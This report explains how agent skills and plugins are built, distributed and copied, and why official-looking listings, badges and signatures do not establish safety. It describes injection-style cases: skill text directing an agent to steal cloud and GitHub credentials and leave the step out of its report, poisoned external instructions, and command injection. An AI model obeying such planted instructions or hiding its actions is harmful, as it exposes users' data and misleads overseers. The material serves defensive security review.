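# Third-party and marketplace AI agent skills: why packaging and official appearance do not guarantee trust

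## What an agent skill is and what it can do once installed

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or releasing a new version of a website. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. The model picks an action, such as opening a file, running a command or querying a service. The software around the model, called the client, carries out the action and returns the result. The model then uses that result to pick the next action, and this repeats until the task is done. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot are clients that many programmers use.

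Organisations write their own skills and also get them from software vendors, public catalogues and code repositories. Skills usually come neatly packaged, sometimes under a well-known company's name, which can make them look safe even when they are not. The damage an unsafe skill can do depends on what an agent does with it after installation.

### What the folder contains and when the agent reads it

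A skill requires only one file, SKILL.md, which is plain text. It opens with a few lines of metadata, including at least a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Agent Skills, the website of the open specification, lists scripts, reference materials and templates as optional additions. Anthropic devised the format, and its launch post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

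Clients load skills in three stages, a design called progressive disclosure, because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window). At startup, the client puts the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before any request. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one), according to Anthropic's reference page *Agent Skills*. When a request matches a description, the agent reads the body of SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. The agent opens the skill's other files only if the instructions point to them and the task needs them.

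In this last stage, the agent reads reference files into its context window, while scripts run and return only their output. This saves tokens, but it also means the model can run code it has never read.

By default, an installed skill's description is in the system prompt of every session, even when nobody is using the skill. The model relies on that description to judge whether the skill applies, so the skill's author writes the text that determines when it is used.

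### One request, followed through

Suppose an employee installs the harmless skill below. Its folder also holds a script, `total.py`, and a reference file, `currencies.md`.

```markdown
---
name: expense-summary
description: Totals a month's expenses by category. Use when the
  user asks about monthly spending or wants an expense summary.
---

1. Run `scripts/total.py` on the spreadsheet the user names.
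2. Put the totals in a table, largest first.
3. If any amount is not in euros, read `currencies.md` first.
4. Save the table as `summary.md` and tell the user where it is.
```

When the employee starts the agent, the client loads only the skill's name and description. The employee then asks how much the team spent in March and names a spreadsheet. The request fits the description, so the agent opens SKILL.md, which adds its four numbered lines to the conversation. The agent checks the currency column and finds only euros, so it doesn't open `currencies.md`. It runs the script, gets back a list of categories and sums, arranges them in a table, saves the table to disk and reports where the file is.

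The employee's question produced a new file as well as an answer because of line 4, a sentence in English. If someone rewrote that line to have the agent post the table to an outside web address, the same question could leak the company's spending figures without any change to the code.

A skill's instructions also remain in place after the task is done. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that in Claude Code the text of a skill stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, and it advises authors to write standing instructions with that in mind. The guide also describes how an author can use a special notation to place a command inside SKILL.md. Claude Code runs the command and inserts its output before the model sees the text, so the model has no part in deciding whether the command runs. Anthropic's beginner's example uses this feature to fetch a programmer's latest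 edits for the model to summarise. Administrators can switch the feature off for most skills, but not for those that come with Claude Code or those that the organisation itself manages centrally.

### Skills, MCP servers, plugins and software packages

Skills are often distributed with other components, and people use the names loosely. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) distinguishes them using the example of a deployment assistant, an agent that helps a company release software. The skill explains how the company prepares a release, which checks to run and what to do when one fails. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. In the example, it connects the agent to the live deployment platform so the agent can check a service's status or roll back a bad release.

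OpenAI's developer page *Skills* also assigns data, authentication, authorisation and actions to the server, and the workflow to the skill. A server can enforce permissions by refusing a request from someone who lacks them, whereas an instruction in a skill, such as "never release on a Friday", works only as long as the model follows it.

A plugin is an installable bundle that can contain skills and other components. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes skills as the format for writing workflows and plugins as the unit for distributing them. In Claude Code, a plugin can also add MCP servers, agents and hooks, which are commands that the client runs automatically at set moments. Red Hat warned in an August 2026 guide to plugin security that a hook set for the start of a session runs every time, before the user has typed anything. Someone who installs a plugin for one skill may therefore also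 install code that runs whether or not anyone uses that skill. Claude Code has a details screen that can list a plugin's components before installation, but for plugins from a local or custom marketplace it may show only a notice that the components will be discovered at installation, according to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*.

An ordinary software package, such as a library for reading PDF files, consists of code that other programs call, and its documentation usually contains nothing that runs. With a skill, the agent acts on the prose itself. The model interprets it afresh each time, alongside the user's request and everything else in the context window, so the same skill can produce different behaviour under different models. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, recommends testing a skill on every model the organisation uses.

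Reviewing a skill's scripts alone covers only part of the skill. Red Hat demonstrates this with two versions of a short instruction. The first has the agent check a project's configuration file and report missing entries. The second keeps that text and adds a few sentences directing the agent to read the user's cloud and GitHub credentials, include them in a web request, and leave the step out of its report. Neither version contains a script, so a tool that analyses code would have nothing to examine. Red Hat concludes that approving a change to SKILL.md means approving an addition to the model's instructions. Anthropic's review checklist for enterprises starts with reading the entire folder, including prose and scripts. Reading only SKILL.md would also be a mistake, because it may describe a script as a simple calculator when the script does something else.

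### Whose authority a skill uses

A skill has no account or password of its own unless its author left one in the files by mistake. The agent carries out the skill's instructions with its own authority, which covers all the files, accounts, credentials, tools and networks it can reach where it runs. A skill that can do almost nothing in one environment can therefore be dangerous in another.

A skill's access varies widely across Anthropic's products. Skills used through the company's programming interface run in a sandboxed container, an isolated environment on a hosted machine, where they have no network access and cannot install additional software. In Claude Code, which runs on a user's own computer, a skill has the same network access as any other program there. On the claude.ai website, a skill has full, partial or no network access, depending on user and administrator settings.

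Suppose the expense skill's script is faulty or hostile. Inside the container, the script can read the March spreadsheet and whatever else the session holds, but it cannot send any of it to an outside server. It can still return wrong totals, which the employee may believe. If the same skill, unchanged, runs on the employee's laptop with no further restrictions, its script can open any file the employee can open, including saved access keys for the company's cloud services, and send what it finds anywhere.

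A skill can also reach other systems through the agent's existing connections. Anthropic's enterprise guide rates any reference to an MCP server's tools as a high concern, because it extends access beyond the skill. If the employee's agent is already connected to the customer database, a sentence in a skill can direct the agent to use it, even though the skill's folder contains neither the connection nor the password.

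Clients impose some checks on agents, most visibly by asking the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code, a skill can waive some of these requests. Its `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the agent may use without asking, from when the skill is invoked until the user sends another message. If the skill came with a project's files, the field takes effect only after the user accepts a dialog stating that they trust the folder. Anthropic tells users to review such skills before accepting, since "a skill can grant itself broad tool access". The field gives the agent no new passwords or connections, but it removes a chance for the user to refuse an action. The rule that a skill has no authority of its own therefore holds for access but is weaker for approval.

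### From one company's format to a common package

Anthropic introduced skills for its own products on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. OpenAI added skills to Codex the same month (TechBriefly, *OpenAI launches Skills in Codex*, 2025). A skill folder written for one company's agent could now work in a competitor's, which made skills worth collecting and exchanging.

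Public catalogues followed within weeks. In January 2026 Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications, announced an open skills ecosystem with a command-line tool for installing skills. Its registry, skills.sh, builds on Anthropic's specification, and some of its most popular entries come from people who are not software developers, according to Anthropic's *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard*. Users of the OpenClaw agent can install a skill from another marketplace, ClawHub, with a single command. Attackers had already published malicious skills on ClawHub when Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied it from February to May 2026. Anyone with a code repository and a correctly formatted catalogue file can host a marketplace for Claude Code, as Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* explains.

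Clients now shared a skill format but had no common way to package skills. An author who wanted to distribute a skill together with an MCP server had to maintain a separate manifest, the small file that describes a package, for each client, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026, addresses this with a shared layout that puts the manifest at the top of the folder, skills in one fixed place and MCP settings in another. Vercel started the proposal and developed it with Amazon Web Services, Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor editor), GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*. Google joined as a core maintainer on the day of publication (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026, *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*). Apache Magpie, a project that distributes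 its own skills, still ships older client-specific manifests beside the new one because no single manifest worked in every client as of August 2026.

Conforming to the standard does not mean that anyone has checked a plugin, though the list of companies behind the standard can easily give that impression. Kirschner, one of its core maintainers, lists publisher identity, provenance, signatures, permissions and sandboxing among the matters that the standard leaves to clients. Its rules on file paths keep a client from loading package files from outside the plugin's folder, but they do not limit what a program from the plugin does once it is running. The manifest needs only two entries, the version of the standard and a name for the plugin. It may also name an author, but under the specification published by Agent Plugins, a client checks little more than whether that entry is text in the right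 format, so anyone can enter a famous company's name and the plugin will still conform.

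## How vendor skills, internal wrappers and copied examples enter an organisation

Employees can add a skill to an agent from a vendor's catalogue or a public marketplace, use one that a colleague wrote, or copy a folder from someone else's code repository. Once installed, a skill works the same way whichever route it took. The routes differ in who in the organisation knows about the skill, what record remains of its arrival, and who would fix it if it were faulty.

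### A vendor's catalogue

Catalogue skills take the least effort to add. Claude's directory offers skills from Anthropic and professionally built ones from partner companies, according to Anthropic's *What are skills*. An employee adds one by clicking a button in the directory. The skill is then on by default, according to Anthropic's *Browse skills, connectors, and plugins in one directory*. ChatGPT administrators can let members install a plugin themselves or install it for the whole workspace by default, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. With a workspace-wide installation, employees may receive skills they never asked for.

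A settings page in the employee's account records each skill and when the employee enabled it. Employees cannot edit a skill from the directory, so they all use the publisher's text, and the publisher is fairly clearly responsible for correcting any faults. According to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, the company creates, tests and maintains its own skills.

When users want a vendor skill to work differently, Anthropic tells them to download a copy, modify it and "upload it as your own". The edited copy then appears among the employee's personal skills, and the employee has to keep it up to date. A vendor skill can become an internal one in a few minutes, with most of its text unchanged.

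Catalogue skills can also reach more machines than the employee expects. When someone signs in to Claude Code with their Claude account, it loads the skills they have turned on in that account, and it checks for changes about every ten minutes. A skill that an employee added on the website, where an administrator had restricted network access, may therefore load on a laptop where those restrictions don't apply. Organisations can switch this synchronisation off.

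### A public marketplace

A developer usually starts this route by typing one command into a terminal. The installer fetches the folder from the publisher's repository and puts it where the agent looks for skills, often a hidden folder in the developer's home directory. Few other people will notice, because adding a few text files to a folder the developer already controls looks like ordinary work. In *5 Claude Agent Skills Risks Every CISO Should Know*, Borah (2026) warns heads of information security that their company's security monitoring registers no event when someone pulls a SKILL.md from GitHub, and that no central register lists the skills on employees' machines. Borah offers no measurements of this.

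The record of an installation depends on the installer. When a developer installs a skill for their own use, the tool behind skills.sh adds an entry to a lock file in their home directory. According to Mintlify's *Lock files*, the entry gives the source repository, the path within it, the dates of installation and last update, and a hash of the folder, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. The lock file covers only that person's computer, and its entry is not included when they copy the skill folder somewhere else.

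GitHub's installer writes the repository, the version and a hash into SKILL.md, so the record travels with the file (GitHub, 2026). A companion command uses the hash to check for newer versions. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the command has to prompt the user for the source of any skill installed by hand or with another tool. A user who inherited the folder from a predecessor may not know the source.

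The publisher would normally fix a fault in a skill, and users would get the fix by running an update, but some publishers delete their repositories or make them private. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, tried to download all 19,830 skills that skills.sh listed with at least 20 installations on 4 March 2026, and could not reach 1,367 of them (about 7%) for these reasons. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, failed for the same reasons to retrieve about 21% of the 196,134 listings on SkillsMP, a marketplace that periodically collects skills from public repositories. A copy installed before the source was removed still works, but its user has nowhere to get a fix.

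### A colleague's skill

Skills written inside an organisation range from a page of house style to an internal wrapper, which adds the organisation's name and instructions to an outside service, library or skill. In Claude, the author can share a skill with chosen colleagues or publish it to a skill library for the whole organisation.

Sharing a skill needs no approval from an owner, Claude's term for a top administrator in an organisation. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes a setting that determines whether publishing a skill to the organisation's library does. Team plans normally start with open publishing, which puts a submission straight into the library. Enterprise organisations that have not chosen a setting start with open publishing if automatic scanning is on, and with review by an owner if it is off. Even where the organisation requires review,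 people with the right to review can publish their own skills without a second person looking. An employee therefore can't tell from a skill's presence in the library whether anyone except its author has read it.

If a skill is reviewed, the reviewer sees every file in the exact version submitted, the scan result, who submitted the skill and, for an update, the changes since the last version. Anthropic does not say that the review screen shows where the submitter got the files.

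Claude's audit log records who shared a skill and with whom, but not what the skill contained. The administrators' inventory adds names, sharing status and scan results for skills that employees created or shared, but not the files. After an incident, an investigator could learn that a skill called "invoice-helper" went to twelve people in May and still have to ask its author what instructions it contained. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's administrators can download and read a skill, and can see its owner, number of users, recent use, and creation and last-update dates. Members with the right permission can also install a skill for their colleagues, so that ChatGPT uses it automatically.

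A colleague who writes a skill is the obvious person to fix it until they leave. If they leave, a published skill remains in the Claude library, managed by the organisation, and a ChatGPT administrator can transfer ownership to someone else. The skill stays available, but the new owner may not know how it works. Anthropic advises users to read any skill from a less-trusted source before enabling it, "including one shared by a colleague".

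### Files copied from a repository

Copying a skill requires no marketplace or installer. A developer who finds a useful skill in a public repository can copy its folder into a company project and commit it, or ask an agent to do so. Everyone who works on the project then receives the skill with the other project files, whether or not they chose it.

A colleague will see the copy being added only if the project has someone review changes, and research on ordinary files suggests that this is uncommon. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) examined 690,500 cases of copying between open-source projects and could link only 4.8% of them to a pull request, the usual way developers submit a change for review. Companies may review more strictly than the projects in this sample, many of which are small or personal.

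The project's version history shows who added the files and when, but it shows where they came from only if the developer wrote that down. Because the folder has no link to its source, whoever copied the skill or now maintains the project has to fix it, and that person may not know that it came from outside.

### A finance team's skill with parts from elsewhere

A single skill can combine material that arrived by several routes. In an invented example, an analyst on a company's finance team writes a skill called "quarterly-report" and publishes it to the company's library.

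```markdown
---
name: quarterly-report
description: Builds the finance team's quarterly report. Use when
  someone asks for quarterly results or the board summary.
metadata:
  author: Finance Team
---

1. Get the quarter's entries with the `ledger` server's tools.
2. Run `scripts/reconcile.py` to match them against invoices.
3. Write the report and save it to the finance drive with the
   `svc-reports` account.
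```

`ledger` is an MCP server run by the vendor of the company's accounting software. The analyst copied `reconcile.py` from a public repository in March. `svc-reports` is a service account (an account for a program, not a person) that the IT department created for an older reporting job. Its key is stored on the machine where the agent runs. Only the first part in the table below is the finance team's own work.

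| Part | Who made it | Who can change it | What the skill's folder shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in SKILL.md | The analyst | The analyst | The full text |
| `ledger` MCP server | The accounting vendor | The vendor, at any time | The server's name |
| `reconcile.py` | A stranger on GitHub | The analyst, in this copy | The code, but not its source |
| `svc-reports` account | The IT department | The IT department | The account's name |

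The name "Finance Team" is accurate, since the team wrote the instructions and stands behind the report. But a colleague who trusts the skill because of that name is also trusting an accounting vendor, a stranger and a set of permissions that IT chose for another purpose. Red Hat describes trust in such a chain as transitive, meaning that a user who agrees to install a plugin has in effect agreed to every script and server it calls, without being asked about any of them. The vendor can change what the `ledger` tools return without anyone editing the skill, so the company would have no edit to review.

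In June, the stranger discovers that `reconcile.py` skips credit notes, which record refunds to customers, and fixes the script. The company's copy still contains the error, and the next quarterly report overstates revenue. A director who spots the discrepancy calls the finance team, because its name is on the skill. The analyst checks the instructions and then the vendor's data, and finds both correct. Nothing in the folder shows that someone else wrote the script and fixed the error months ago.

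The service account is just as hard to judge from the folder. IT may have given it access to payroll because the older job needed it. Payroll appears nowhere in the skill, but any script or instruction that uses the account can read those records too. A list of the company's skills would not show this access. If the company used ChatGPT, its administrators would see the analyst's name, the number of users and the date of the last edit, which describe only the wrapper.

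### How much copying there is

The largest count comes from *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Grouping the files by hash left 1,877,981 distinct texts, and the remaining 50.5% of the files were byte-for-byte copies.

Two people are very unlikely to independently write identical files, so most of these matches must come from copying or from a tool that generated the same file twice. The matches do not show who had the text first. They cover only SKILL.md, because the researchers listed the other files in the folder for only one copy of each text. A folder whose SKILL.md is identical to a well-known skill's may still contain a different script.

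The dataset covers only public repositories, and GitHub's search leaves out most forks (copies of whole repositories made through GitHub) and inactive projects. How much copying goes on in companies' private repositories is unknown. Among the public ones, copying is very uneven. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traced the history of the files in GitSkills and found that 64.2% of repositories shared no skill with any other. Those that did copy took whole catalogues or large bundles far more often than single skills. A team that wanted one skill may therefore have received dozens and had no reason to read most of them.

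Exact matching misses edited copies. To find these, Zhu and colleagues built a detector that splits each SKILL.md into metadata, prose and code, compares two skills part by part, and combines the similarity scores into an estimated probability that the pair are clones. They ran it on 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, after setting aside files with almost no content. Exact duplicates made up 14.6% of the skills, but 66.8% belonged to at least one clone pair. In 95.3% of the pairs, the two skills came from different authors.

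The 66.8% figure is less certain than the 14.6%. It counts pairs that scored at least 0.80, and lowering the threshold to 0.60 raises it to 89.0%. Zhu and colleagues call their figure conservative because 0.80 was the strictest threshold they tried. At that threshold, about 98% of the pairs the detector marked as clones in a 300-pair test set were clones. But half of the test pairs were clones, while nearly all of the roughly 5 billion pairs the detector scored on SkillsMP were presumably unrelated. If it wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would report about 500,000 false clones, nearly half of the 1.06 million it found. The test set's 150 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out an error rate that low. The researchers acknowledge that precision may differ in a collection of mostly unrelated pairs.

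Even a correctly identified clone pair does not prove that one skill derives from the other. Two developers may have worked from the same product manual, asked the same model for a draft, or copied from a third skill that the study didn't include. Similarity also cannot show which skill came first. Showing that one derives from the other takes further evidence, such as a fork, commit dates or a credit to the original author.

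In one of the study's examples, a skill for testing websites for a security flaw contained 26 blocks of code. Another developer published a version with no code in its SKILL.md, after moving the material into separate files. Comparing the code alone would have revealed no overlap, but the second version still named the first developer as its author, which showed where it came from.

A skill's resemblance to a dangerous one is likewise a reason for a security team to inspect it, but not enough to conclude that it is dangerous. Zhu and colleagues searched their collection for code associated with known types of security weakness and found it in 938 skills, which had clone links to 6,376 others. Only 16% of the links led to a skill that contained the same kind of code.

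### Whether later changes reach the copies

A correction to a skill helps the people who copied it only if it reaches their copies. Finding out how often this happens requires knowing when each repository first acquired each skill. Seddik established this from the change history of each file, which gave 2,193,119 dated adoptions between October 2025 and July 2026. When a repository added ten or more skills at once and a single earlier holder had at least half of those already in circulation, Seddik treated that holder as the source.

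The reconstructed dates are reliable. Of the 1,534 folders where an installer had recorded the skill's origin, 94.6% had a reconstructed date within seven days of the recorded one. The reconstructed sources are much less reliable, matching the installer's record in only 26.7% of cases, because the rule tends to pick a large catalogue over the place where an individual skill began. Seddik therefore treats the results as evidence of how skills are distributed, not of who wrote them.

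Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. A second measure does not require identifying the source. It checks whether all repositories that hold exactly the same version of a skill in a given week move to the same next version. They did so in 11.1% of changes. The test is strict, since a single repository that stays behind is enough to fail it. Groups spread over several owners almost never passed, and the odds of a consistent change were about three times as high for groups with a single owner.

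Gao and colleagues reached a similar result by another method. They matched skills in GitHub projects to entries on skills.sh by name and text, and followed 2,462 matched copies until May 2026. Of these, 1,295 (53%) had no local changes after adoption, and 40.2% of that group had missed at least one source update. Another 689 copies had changed both locally and at the source, and 62.3% of them had diverged from the source. Together, these figures mean that about 260 of some 1,210 copies with a changed source, or 21%, matched the newer text. The method misses renamed or heavily rewritten copies, but the agreement with Seddik's 20.9% makes it less likely that either result is due to the method used.

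Seddik contrasts the 20.9% with copied code, where projects adopt security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. That range comes from He and colleagues, who traced 17,314 commits in which a project had copied a file with a known vulnerability. The exact corrected file later appeared in the project in 47% of cases. In 84%, someone at least replaced the vulnerable version, possibly for an unrelated reason. The true share of repairs lies in between, and He and colleagues warn against reading the range as a patch rate.

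The comparison probably makes skills look worse than they are. The code figures cover security fixes, which people have a strong reason to adopt, while Seddik counted all edits, including ones a copier might sensibly ignore. Copied skills have also had less time to receive updates. Where He and colleagues could measure the delay, the median copy of vulnerable code was fixed after 640 days. The skill format was only about ten months old at the end of Seddik's data, so no copied skill had existed for even half that long. Some copies that lag behind may still catch up. For now, an organisation that relies on a copied skill should expect to have to find corrections itself.

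### Whether risky skills spread faster

In Seddik's data, potentially dangerous skills spread less widely through this network of copies than chance would predict. The study flagged skills that bundle executable files, approve tools in advance or tell the agent to take risky actions. These skills reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with the 41.1% expected if the flags were randomly reassigned.

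The flags mark what a skill can do, and many flagged skills are probably useful tools that need those capabilities. The result therefore does not show that deliberately malicious skills spread slowly. It is evidence against the idea that risk itself helps a skill spread, although a reach of more than a quarter of repositories is still considerable.

Adapting a skill can make it more dangerous. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) sorted 1,126 cases of adaptation into 46 patterns. Seddik found that modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. The increase came from owners replacing their copy with another version of the skill that already had this ability, while the owners' own edits added and removed it about equally often. An organisation therefore has more reason to review a skill again when someone switches to a different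 version than when a colleague makes a small local edit.

Because a small number of repositories supply almost all copies, checking those few can have a large effect. Seddik used data up to April 2026 to rank repositories by how likely others were to copy from them, and calculated that removing flagged skills from the top 100 would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of flagged skills. Even the best possible choice of repositories, made with hindsight, would have prevented only about a quarter, since roughly half of those adoptions involved skills that did not exist before April. An organisation that reviews the main sources would therefore still need to check the skills it receives.

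### What a copy leaves behind

A copied skill can work perfectly and still lack most of the information an organisation needs to maintain it. The author's name is often the first detail removed. Gao and colleagues examined 188 copies that developers had altered when adopting them and found changes to details of origin and distribution in 33. Licences and claims of authorship were the only content that adopters frequently deleted. These developers may mean no harm, since someone tidying a file for internal use has little reason to keep a stranger's name at the top, but the next reader will take the skill for the company's own work.

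Only 16% of the skills on skills.sh and 9% of those in ordinary projects declared a licence in their metadata. Some authors put the licence in a separate file at the top of the repository, and a developer who copies only the skill's folder leaves that file behind. The organisation may then not know whether it is allowed to use the text, change it or pass it on to customers.

Losing the record of where a copy came from makes updates harder to find. A study by He and colleagues found a usable pointer to the source in only 4.3% of its copying cases, and one that also identified the version in 2.0%. These are minimum figures, because the researchers searched commit messages, review discussions and part of the copied content, and may have missed notes elsewhere. However, files with a documented origin were barely more up to date than the others, since someone still has to check the source and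 fetch the new version.

Files copied into a project through a pull request had a median age of 2 days at the time, compared with 175 days for files added without one. Review may not be the cause of this difference, because active projects might be more likely both to use pull requests and to copy recent files.

The most serious problem with copying code may be that later security warnings don't reach the copy. Security advisories usually name a product and its affected versions, and scanning tools compare those details with a project's list of declared components, which doesn't include copied files. PointCloudLibrary, a toolkit for processing three-dimensional scans, contained code copied from the zlib compression library. The zlib developers had fixed a vulnerability in that code, but the copy remained unfixed for nearly nine years, and no dependency scanner could connect it to the advisory.

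Copied skills have the same weakness, and renaming makes them harder to find. One skill in Zhu and colleagues' collection, written for security testers, contained commands that give an outsider control of a computer. Of its 22 clones, 21 belonged to other authors, and eight also contained such commands. If a marketplace removed the original and published a warning under its name, employees with one of those eight clones could search their machines for that name and find nothing.

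## The argument from "official" to "safe", premise by premise

An employee choosing a skill rarely knows its history. They see a catalogue page with a company's name and logo, perhaps a badge, and a button. If the page looks official, many people will press the button without asking why the skill should be safe. Written out, their reasoning would run roughly as follows:

1. The skill comes from the publisher it appears to come from.
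2. Someone competent examined it and found it acceptable.
3. The examination covered everything that affects how the skill behaves.
4. What runs is what the examiner saw.
5. What is acceptable in general is acceptable here.

Therefore, the skill is safe to install.

A skill is "safe" in a particular place if the organisation would accept everything it does there, with the access it has there. The argument needs all five premises to be true. If they are, the conclusion is as reliable as the examiner's judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is then about 77% if they fail independently, and it could be as low as 75% if they don't. Someone can therefore be nearly sure of every premise and still have much less reason to be sure of the conclusion.

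A false premise removes a reason to think a skill is safe, but the skill may still be harmless.

### How one skill can fail in five ways

In a hypothetical example, the maker of a company's accounting software offers a skill called "invoice-match". The skill reads invoices from a folder, uploads them to the publisher's server to match them with payments, and saves the result. In each case below, only one premise is false.

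Suppose a stranger publishes the skill under the accounting vendor's name. A marketplace reviewer reads every file and sees that the skill sends invoices to the publisher's server, as its description states. The reviewer accepts this because the vendor already holds its customers' accounts, but the server belongs to the stranger. Reading the files more carefully would not reveal the problem, because the harm comes from who receives the invoices.

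Suppose the vendor did publish the skill, but the reviewer was not competent to examine it. A colleague in marketing read the whole folder before release but did not understand the script, which inserts each customer's name into a command without checking it. A customer who registers under a name that contains a command can then run that command on the computer of anyone who processes their invoice.

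A competent examiner can still miss a problem outside the skill's folder. One line of the skill tells the agent to fetch the latest matching rules from a public wiki and follow them. A security engineer checks every file but does not open the wiki page, where someone has added an instruction to send the invoices to a second address. Anthropic's policy for its software directory bans skills that direct Claude to fetch and follow instructions from outside sources.

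Even a complete examination covers only the version examined. A week later, the vendor rushes out an update that deletes invoices after uploading them, and the employee's client installs it automatically. According to the blog Adventures in Nodeland, a similar automatic download brought a malicious release of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, into the process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps.

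Finally, the skill may be genuine, thoroughly examined and unchanged, but unsuitable for where someone installs it. This can happen without any mistake by the vendor or the examiner. Thousands of shops are happy to upload their invoices to the vendor, but a hospital's billing office that installs the same skill has invoices that name patients and their treatments, and no agreement that allows the vendor to receive them.

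### Which premises the trust signals support

A trust signal can be accurate and still support only one premise. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes separate checks for the skills the company publishes. A scan checks whether the content appears safe to ship, a live test checks whether the skill helps, and a signature checks whether the shipped files are the ones that were reviewed. The table below applies the same approach to the signals that someone choosing a skill is likely to see.

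| Signal | What it records | Premise it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace listing | The operator accepted the entry | 2, if the operator examines what it lists; otherwise none |
| Publisher's name | Text the publisher typed, or an identity the operator checked | 1, if the operator checked it; otherwise none |
| Verified badge | The publisher or skill met the operator's rules for that badge | Usually 1; also 2 if the rules include a review |
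| Popularity | How many people starred, rated or installed something | None |
| Scan pass | A scanner found nothing it counts as serious | 2 in part, and 3 only for the material it read |
| Signature | The files have not changed since the holder of a key signed them | 4, if the examiner saw the signed files; also 1, if the key is known to be the publisher's |
| Pin | The client will fetch one exact version | 4, if the examiner saw that version |

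None of these signals supports the premise that a generally acceptable skill is acceptable for a particular agent, because the operator or publisher who issues a signal does not know which accounts and files that agent can reach.

Popularity supports none of the five premises. Many users may well notice a skill that crashes or gives obviously wrong answers, but they are much less likely to notice one that quietly copies a password. A skill's star count may also belong to the repository that hosts it. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the security firm AIR got its test skill added to a repository with about 36,000 stars, and the skill inherited that count. OpenClaw's rules for ClawHub forbid publishers to manipulate metrics and trust signals, so its operators evidently consider such manipulation a risk. The *Terms of Service* of Agent Skills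 Finder, a smaller catalogue, state that search rankings, favourites and ratings are not endorsements.

Similar badges can have different meanings, so someone who learned what a badge means in one marketplace could easily misread one in another. On GitHub's marketplace for apps, a badge can mean that the publisher has proved it owns its web domain, confirmed an email address and made two-factor login compulsory for its members. GitHub's *About marketplace badges* warns that the company does not inspect third-party code. Another badge there means that the app meets the listing requirements but GitHub has not verified the publisher. Microsoft's *Publisher verification* cautions that the blue badge on apps does not indicate quality. By contrast, according to Anthropic's plugin catalogue, an "Anthropic Verified" badge means that a plugin has had an additional review for quality and safety.

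Signatures may seem to prove more than they do because they look more technical. NVIDIA signs its skills, but its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that "signing does not prove a skill is safe". A harmful folder passes a signature check if nobody has altered it since signing. Provenance records on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, have a similar limit. They link a package to its source code and build, but npm's *Generating provenance statements* explains that they do not guarantee the absence of malicious code.

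Several signals together can also be less informative than they look. A checked name, an identity badge and a signature are all evidence of who published a skill, so a skill could have all three without anyone having examined it.

### What marketplace operators promise

Operators promise less than the appearance of their catalogues might suggest. Developers who submit a skill or plugin to Anthropic's directory accept its Software Directory Terms, under which Anthropic is "not obligated to monitor" the software or its content, although it may review or test it at any time. Developers also agree to indemnify Anthropic, so if a skill harms someone who then brings a claim against Anthropic, the developer has to cover the cost. In this clause, Anthropic promises nothing to the person who installed the skill. A listing does not create a partnership, and developers need Anthropic's written approval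 to suggest that it endorses them.

Anthropic does check submissions, although its terms leave it free to do less. Its directory policy describes initial and ongoing reviews. According to its submission guide, Anthropic scans each new version of a plugin, and by default an Anthropic reviewer publishes each version that passes. For some plugins, however, later versions that pass can go live without a reviewer.

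Anthropic also warns users in its plugin catalogue that there are "limits to what Anthropic is able to review" and advises them to install plugins only from developers they trust. Anthropic's *Claude Code Plugins Directory* introduces a "curated directory of high-quality plugins" but warns that the company cannot verify that plugins will work as intended "or that they won't change". Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains that passing the scan the company offers to Enterprise customers does not guarantee safety in every respect.

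OpenAI divides responsibility in much the same way. Its *App Developer Terms* (2025), which cover apps and connectors, make each developer "solely responsible" for their app, require developers to indemnify OpenAI, and put OpenAI under no obligation to monitor apps or connectors. OpenAI's separate *Plugin guidelines* cover plugins that contain skills. Under these guidelines, OpenAI scans skills automatically and accepts submissions only from verified individuals or organisations.

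ClawHub publishes an audit for each skill, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes these as "strong safety signals" but "not a guarantee that a release is risk-free". The best result, Pass, means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. The public summary omits low-confidence findings, so the scanners may have found something even when the page is clean. The audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together as a user would expect. OpenClaw tells users to apply their own judgement before granting sensitive access, especially to tools that can run commands or edit data.

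Vercel's catalogue, skills.sh, also scans skills, but its *Terms of use* state that the site cannot guarantee the safety of any skill it lists. They advise users to read SKILL.md and the source repository before installing a skill "on a system that matters".

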